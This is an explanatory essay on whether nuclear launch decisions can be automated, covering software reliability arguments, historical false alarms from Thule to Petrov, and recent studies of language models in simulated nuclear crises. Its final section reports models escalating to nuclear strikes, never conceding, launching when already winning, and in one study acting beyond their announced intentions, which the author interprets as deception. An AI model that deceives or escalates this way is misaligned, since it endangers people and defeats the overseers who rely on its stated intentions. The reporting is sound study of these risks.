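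The panel conceded that nobody could test the full system short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If a type of missile hits the target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same proportion in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. Engineers could also run many simulated battles, and feed simulated attacks into the system once it was in orbit.

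The debate was bitter at times. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1985) wrote in a letter that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to support the campaign against SDI. In *Star Wars Software*, a reply to Parnas and another critic, panel members Cohen and Seitz insisted that their report was about technology and management and that proposing national policy was not their job. The United States never built the full system, so the two sides' claims were never tested in battle.

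The Eastport panel answered Parnas's claim that a large system can't be trusted without a full-scale test by pointing out that tests of the parts are evidence about the whole if the parts really are independent. In its report, the panel also warned against assuming independence too easily. Complex programs such as operating systems can seem to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in ways nobody planned for.

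The reply works much less well for a decision to launch. A missile defence that succeeds 16 times in 20 has some value, because it can miss some targets and still save cities. But a launch system that was right about 16 of 20 false alarms would have started four wars. Designers cannot divide the decision among independent units either, because a launch by one unit would put the whole country at war. The panel itself wanted tight coordination for the central command authority.

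The panel did not propose automatic retaliation either. It wrote that using SDI's sensors for warning "does not imply an automatic response" and could give people more time to decide. Strategic forces would need human intervention, though a purely defensive force might need less.

### Evidence beyond the record

Engineers judge an aircraft or a reactor by their knowledge of how it works as well as by the time since it last failed. They make small changes to designs they already trust, keep the critical parts simple, and build in a margin of safety. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence, and supporters of automation can fairly say that the calculations above leave it out.

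Knowing how a system is designed is most useful when the system is simple. A launch rule like Perimeter's, with a few sensors and a few conditions, might fit on a page, and an engineer could check every combination of inputs. This is much harder for the AI systems now under discussion because, as Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, everything they have learned is stored in a vast number of numerical settings. Governments would want AI because it can interpret complicated evidence that a simple rule cannot, but the same complexity makes its behaviour hard to predict.

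A developer's reputation is also limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to development methods. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable product in each of five earlier projects, the chance that it does so again is 6/7. That leaves a one-in-seven chance that the next product falls short, which is high for a nuclear system. They think even the 6/7 figure is probably optimistic, because projects differ.

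Simulations can include situations that have never happened, such as an alarm during a cyberattack when half of the satellites are missing. They can test a system much more harshly than an ordinary year of service, and may reveal serious faults cheaply. But somebody has to decide the correct response to each simulated alarm. Engineers could use data like those on the 1979 training tape to simulate either an attack or a misplaced tape. They would have to mark "launch" as the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, and repeating the test would not remove this ambiguity.

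A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what the program should do. Unlike testing, it can cover every possible input. For instance, engineers might prove that a program can never send a launch order unless three separate conditions hold. This would be a gain because it would rule out a class of programming errors that tests might miss.

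A proof covers only what is in the specification. Engineers can prove that the program launches when its inputs meet the definition of an attack, but not that those inputs always mean an attack is happening. Parnas argued that a proof would mean little for SDI because nobody knew how to write the right specification, and proofs at the time covered only small programs with neat mathematical tasks. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of none yet. By 2011 they reported better tools and more experience, but complained that nobody was counting how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

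A simple program with a proof, millions of simulated trials and a long clean record would justify much more confidence than the record alone. Littlewood and Strigini still expected the combined evidence to fall short of the most demanding targets, often by several orders of magnitude. They suggested that in such cases society should either openly accept a higher risk or not use the system for that purpose.

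Reliability targets in civil nuclear power can be very high. According to a 2011 article, the automatic protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had to have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing when needed, and a later British design required 1 in a billion. When the data are unclear, shutting down a reactor is fairly safe, because an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. But a launch system that didn't fire when the evidence was unclear would lose some of its deterrent value.

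### The human record is short too

Supporters of automation can apply the same argument to people. No leader has launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm, but decades without a mistaken launch prove little about human reliability if a hundred successes prove little about a machine's.

They are right about the statistics. The nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. With no mistaken launches in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent a year for each state, which is 120 times the limit of 1 in 20,000. Even that bound is too favourable, because it treats nine very different command systems as one and counts years in which some of them could not have launched on warning. Leaders also change, and a new president has no record of handling nuclear alarms. Nobody can run 60,000 simulated crises with them to find out how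 they would react.

This weakens the earlier figure of 60,000 years, which assumed that people almost never launch by mistake. If they do so as often as Barrett and colleagues' median estimate suggests, about 0.45 percent a year for each country, then about 670 years without a failure would be enough evidence that a machine does better. That is still far longer than any early record.

The human record also includes officers' reasons for doubting particular alarms, and some of those reasons came from outside the warning system. Investigators can ask whether they would apply again. Leaders and officers also do not share a single flaw the way copies of a program can, although they may share training, doctrine and fear.

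The fairest comparison would be to run the machine alongside people for years without giving it any authority, and record what each would have done. A single bad recommendation from the machine would count heavily against it. But if both were right about the same hundred alarms, either could still have a true failure rate of up to 3 percent, and the test would not show which was safer.

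## How have warning and defence systems failed after working well?

Since 1960, people have had to judge whether nuclear alarms were real, and enough American records are now public to follow some of those judgements minute by minute. In every nuclear case below, someone decided not to act on a false report of an attack. Conventional air defences have made similar errors in combat that nobody caught in time.

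### The moon over Thule, 1960

The first radar station of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later, it reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, as Ray records in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, but nobody had thought of the moon. The Air Force had also planned a second type of radar for Thule, partly to reduce false alarms, but spending limits had delayed it and builders started work on it only that month.

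Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. In other versions, officers calmly checked the system. In a television re-creation described by Time, the computers gave no launch point or predicted impact points for the objects, so the NORAD commander decided within minutes that they were not missiles. In an often-repeated story, an officer also asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

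A machine instructed to launch at 99.9 percent certainty would have done so unless its designers had thought to require an identified launch point as well. In 1960 the United States still relied mainly on bombers, which commanders could have recalled.

### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s the Americans had warning satellites as well as radars, and could check one against the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to a Senate committee, treats this cross-check as fundamental. But NORAD's computers processed the data before sending warnings to the other command posts, and an error there could produce a warning of an attack that no sensor had detected.

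On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display falsely showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, as the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained to President Carter in a memo, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The radars had detected no missiles, and the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. Officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and a conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. By then fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president on board.

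Engineers were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion.

The sources disagree on other details. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on increased alert, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) say missile and bomber forces did. A separate National Security Archive posting reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was trying to reassure the president, but he was better placed than later writers to know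 what the forces had done.

The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning about some 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Kimball's date seems more likely, because an alarm in June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. and included false counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles.

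The June alarm started at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Brown described it in another memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's screen showed two missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles too. It soon displayed 220 that had supposedly all landed, which people in the Pentagon could check for themselves.

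The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the conference.

The cause was a faulty chip in a computer that prepared messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to check its lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff saw nothing wrong and had no way to see what they were sending.

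Engineers installed a software check to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. On 6 June the error came back, the check did not catch it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The faulty chip cost 46 cents, but according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, fixing the chip fault and the test procedures behind the 1979 alarm cost more than $16 million.

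Some of the people involved were following automatic rules. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because officers had convened a Threat Assessment Conference, even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed there was no threat. These rules did little harm because crews could shut down engines and aircraft could land.

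Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. GAO said in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering it to attack. Brown was also worried about the opposite error, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real alarm.

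Two other alarms in this period started with real objects. One came on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the call and heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence" in the system. Odom (1979) recounts in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer considered bringing in Brown and Brzezinski but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

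On 15 March 1980 the Soviets fired missiles from a submarine during an exercise. The possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered a false alarm from a satellite.

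Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Operators who checked for visible signs of the missiles found none. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure his report was right, and only relaxed 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

An automatic system that relied on the satellites would have launched. But Petrov could not order a launch, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His superiors could have waited for the ground radars, and Soviet leaders could have sent the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions. Nobody knows whether they would have waited if Petrov had reported that the attack was real.

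On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Within minutes the rocket's track showed that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

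Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would have been less useful here, because Russian planners feared that an enemy might begin with a single warhead, detonated high in the atmosphere to blind the radars before the main attack. Analysts still disagree about how seriously the Russian command took the warning. A system set to launch on a single radar report might have fired, but it would not have if it had been set to wait for explosions.

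### Would a better rule have been enough?

Each of these alarms could have caused a crude automatic rule to produce the wrong response. Supporters of automation would reply that nobody sensible would build such a rule, and that a machine, like a person, can wait until satellite and radar data agree.

| Alarm | Launch on one report | Launch only if satellites and radars agree |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Launch | Impossible at the time, as there were no working warning satellites |
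| Rocket body, October 1979 | Launch | Hold fire |
| Test data, November 1979 | Launch | Hold fire, if the machine reads the sensors directly |
| Soviet exercise, March 1980 | Launch, if it acts on the first estimate of the path | Possibly launch, as the missiles were real |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Launch | Hold fire, if the machine reads the sensors directly |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Launch | Hold fire |
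| Research rocket, 1995 | Launch | Probably hold fire, as the satellites watched American missile fields |

The stricter rule does well and would not have needed Petrov's intuition. However, the comparison favours it because the alarms were already known when the rule was chosen. Engineers would also have had to connect the machine directly to the sensors, because if it had used NORAD's processed data, it could have counted one computer error as agreement between two kinds of sensor.

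The rule also means waiting for the radars. If a nearby submarine destroyed them first, a machine that required both signals might never respond. Engineers would then have to add an exception for lost sensors, which could cause a mistaken launch if the radars broke down.

### How often is an alarm true?

Whether to believe an alarm depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the sensors are. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects an attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is true is then

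d × a ÷ (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack each day, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In a million days it would detect about ten attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be true. If it gave a false alarm on one day in a million instead, about 91 percent of alarms would be true.

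A second type of sensor can make that difference. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. However, the chance that both will detect a real attack falls to 98 percent.

The American system was much noisier than this. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, about one every four days, and four of these led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Designers cannot just make the sensors less sensitive, because the system might then miss an attack. The "always/never rule" of American nuclear policy poses a similar problem. Hays describes it as requiring that the weapons always be usable when the president orders it and never without that order.

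A crisis changes the answer even if the sensors work exactly as before.

| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is true, with one false alarm in 1,000 days | Alarm is true, with one in a million days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

An alarm deserves more weight in a crisis because an attack is more likely, but false alarms may also become more common, because both sides are moving forces and running their equipment in unusual ways. Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day and false alarms become ten times as frequent. An alarm is then true only 9 percent of the time. A leader who ignored the increase in false alarms would wrongly put the chance at 50 percent, the figure in the table.

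Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983 without meaning to (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). Petrov might have found the warning of five missiles more plausible if he had shared his leaders' fears.

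An automatic system would need its own estimate of the chance of attack. If engineers fixed the estimate in peacetime, the system would be too likely to dismiss a real warning in a crisis. Letting the estimate rise with bad news would make the system most likely to launch when both sides were nervous.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires by itself unless the crew stops it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the system also killed three allied airmen.

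On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that category covered missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification request, probably because equipment on the aircraft had failed.

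The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A person authorised the shot, so having someone in the loop was not enough to prevent the mistake.

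On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre describes the incident in his later book *Army of None* (2018). A battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The crew did not realise that the system was in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready.

The crews encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied flights during the main fighting, but nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With dozens of batteries operating, there were potentially millions of occasions on which one could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If each of a million such occasions had a 1 in 500,000 chance of ending in a mistaken shot, the system would be right 99.9998 percent of the time and still shoot down two friendly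 aircraft on average. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

In an earlier failure in February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in its clock grew the longer the computer ran without interruption, making a failure more likely. After about 100 hours, the radar was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

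### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system, Aegis, was among the most advanced in the world, and the Navy's investigation found that it had worked as designed. The recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily on a normal civilian route and transmitting a civilian code.

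Crew members told the captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew had been warned about Iranian F-14 fighters. Only about seven minutes before the missiles hit it, the airliner had taken off from an airport that the military also used. The investigators thought that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort what they saw without realising it.

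This is probably the best case here for giving machines a larger role. Software that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude could have warned the captain that they conflicted. But this does not show that Aegis should decide when to fire, because the radar could not identify the type of aircraft, and a civilian code does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

The captain also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had fired two missiles at another American warship in the Gulf, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The *Stark* did not fire back. A rule that would have saved the airliner might have put a ship like the *Stark* at greater risk.

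### Near misses that stayed secret

Senators Hart and Goldwater learned that NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its computers before June 1980, though its staff thought these might happen two or three times a year. On 28 May 1980 the faulty equipment had already shown thousands of missiles on screens at two command posts for about six seconds, but the public did not learn about it until 2012. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that the Pentagon should fix its computers "with a minimum of publicity". Petrov's alarm also stayed secret until the 1990s, and there is hardly any comparable evidence about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

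The known cases cannot give a reliable failure rate, because some serious incidents may still be secret and because journalists and historians have paid more attention to frightening incidents than to thousands of routine checks. But one well-documented case is enough to prove that a certain kind of failure can happen. The June alarms showed that a single faulty chip could make the country appear to be under attack, even with every sensor working.

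### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts can interact in unexpected ways. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to another, leaving little time to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. Perrow thought the risks of nuclear weapons were so great that the world should abandon them.

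Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. In their high-reliability theory, they attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backup equipment and people, constant training, and a willingness to learn from mistakes.

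Either theory can be hard to disprove. Supporters of normal-accident theory can say that any safe system has not had its accident yet, and supporters of high-reliability theory can say that any organisation that failed was not reliable enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to address this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near misses in the American nuclear forces. High-reliability theory seemed likely to hold for these forces, since they had strict discipline, plenty of backups and no accidental war.

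Sagan found that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false only after the predicted impact time had passed without an explosion. In 1979, simulated data again got into the live warning system.

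According to the Archive, Sagan criticised officials for blaming the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a careless individual instead of asking why the system let such small errors spread so far. He also thought the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

High-reliability theorists can point to improvements. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, which GAO expected to prevent a repeat of the November alarm (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. But GAO reported that false events had still not stopped by 1985; NORAD had learned how to prevent particular errors without eliminating the general problem.

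Scharre agrees with Perrow about autonomous weapons. He expects better design and testing to make accidents rarer but never to rule them out, and he sees the person who authorises each attack as a fail-safe. Removing that person from a nuclear system would also make the system more tightly coupled. In June 1980 officers could keep looking for the source of the false data for half an hour because none of their equipment could launch a missile in the meantime.

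## How do current AI models behave in simulated crises?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions or play a role. In simulations, researchers have put these models in charge of imaginary and real countries, described a crisis, and recorded what the models chose.

The experiments bear on whether models escalate, whether anyone can predict when they will, and whether they keep to limits. These questions are separate because a model might be aggressive but predictable, or mild in most runs and then launch an attack after a small change in wording.

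### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the defence scholar Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. The rivals loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

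Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options adapted from one by the strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The others rose from a return to the starting positions, through diplomatic protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models were given only the descriptions.

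In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities.

| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached a threat against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
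| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions in about 650 moves, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

The 95 percent figure may be a little too high. It includes every action from a limited strike upwards, and two of those are only threats, so a game could count towards it even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Claude described one of its threats against cities as "staying below actual nuclear use", and Payne reports three cases where a model threatened a strategic strike before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

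Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, but both times because the simulation had replaced its move with a more extreme one. The simulation randomly made such replacements at the nuclear levels to imitate accidents, and this happened in 86 percent of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misread the 86 percent as showing that the models had gone further than their own reasoning supported.

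### Deception and deadlines

When the stakes were low, below the level of a nuclear demonstration, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Between a demonstration and a limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see a record of its recent announcements and actions, but they did not adapt.

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The design made deception easy because the models gave their announcement and their action separately, but he reports that nothing instructed them to deceive. Claude's written reasoning fits his interpretation, but this evidence is limited because, as he acknowledges, a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

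Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In nine open-ended games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model and crossed the tactical threshold in only 17 percent of those games. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games.

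In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. It then ordered several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional weapons. A tester who had watched only the open-ended games might have made the same prediction and certified GPT-5.2 as cautious.

The two sets of games differed in their scenarios as well as in the deadline. One of the deadline scenarios included a warning that the opponent planned to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini's deliberate launch came in that scenario, so the model was close to following instructions. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from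 that of the rest of the scenario. A real warning would also combine the two, since a president with seven minutes to decide would be facing an apparent attack.

### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding lost ground. A large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities gained little until either side had used a nuclear weapon, after which they counted in full, so crossing the nuclear threshold made later threats more valuable. The models could not see the scores, but they could see territory change hands.

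The rules also weakened the main reason not to launch. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A model that chose it alone could gain enough territory to win before the other side had a turn to retaliate. No real government could count on avoiding retaliation from an enemy with missile submarines.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, the war-game designers League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result with different rules. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective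 of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

They suggest that escalation may come more from the goals of the game than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in goals and move format, so they do not claim to have settled the question.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute AI models' tendency to escalate to their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a war. Models also learn from the public statements of governments, which exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

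The training text and the objective could both influence how the models behave. If a new objective is enough to change the outcome, the training text cannot be the only cause. The objective cannot fully explain the behaviour either, because the models in Payne's games behaved differently under the same rules. The objective is the more awkward problem for anyone building a launch system, because engineers would have to tell the machine what to protect and what counts as losing.

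### From under 2 percent to 100 percent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and each model recommended one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Each model recommended threatening nuclear force in between 8 and 22 percent of its answers.

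Part of the gap between 2 and 95 percent comes from counting by game instead of by decision. A game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios, and each side's escalation provoking the other.

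Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the opposite extreme, a game in which a nuclear launch was the winning move. A model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy Beta with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

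Each figure below is the share of 30 runs in which the model launched.

| Model | Alpha losing, in English | Alpha already winning, in English | Alpha already winning, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
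| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

When Alpha was already winning, it would have won without launching, but four of the nine models still launched every time in English.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions, crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of Payne's open-ended games and all of his deadline games, and launched in all of Touchent's English runs. GPT-5.2 has no single escalation rate, so a government could not use the rate from one test to predict how the model would behave in a war.

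The extent of escalation also varies. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model games in which nuclear strikes usually stayed small and aimed at military operations, and the games most often ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Payne similarly found that models treated tactical strikes as an ordinary option but seldom chose all-out war.

### Would the same model decide the same way again?

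Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers were the same on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. The figure was 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The models' answers are less erratic than this result suggests. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs only 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). But on 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, so a leader who asked once would not know which kind of answer the next run would have given.

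Engineers could reduce this variation by turning down the benchmark's randomness setting, but that would not make the answers right. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's crises, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. In an earlier study of military crises, Shrivastava and colleagues found that wording could change models' decisions, and reducing randomness would not remove that effect.

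Touchent reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs in which Alpha was already winning. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93 percent, even though the prompt was already in English. When the model was told to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. A Japanese prompt with reasoning in English gave 80 percent, so the language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the prompt.

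Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. That would fit Claude's results, but other models do not follow the same pattern. Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese and more often in French, where its rate was 100 percent. Five models behaved much the same in every language.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. In the benchmark, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different forces and doctrines. For example, answers for China sometimes cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

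In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on its own side. The strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude struck in none of 32 runs when those civilians were American, in 13 when they were French, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. In another version, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs as leader of the United States, but never struck the United States as leader of China.

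The test was informal, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. If the pattern holds up, it is a serious problem for military users. Nobody had asked the model to value nationalities differently, and a tester who used only fictional countries would have missed that behaviour.

### Are people any calmer?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in some form, and it was hard to predict when. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their written justifications cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

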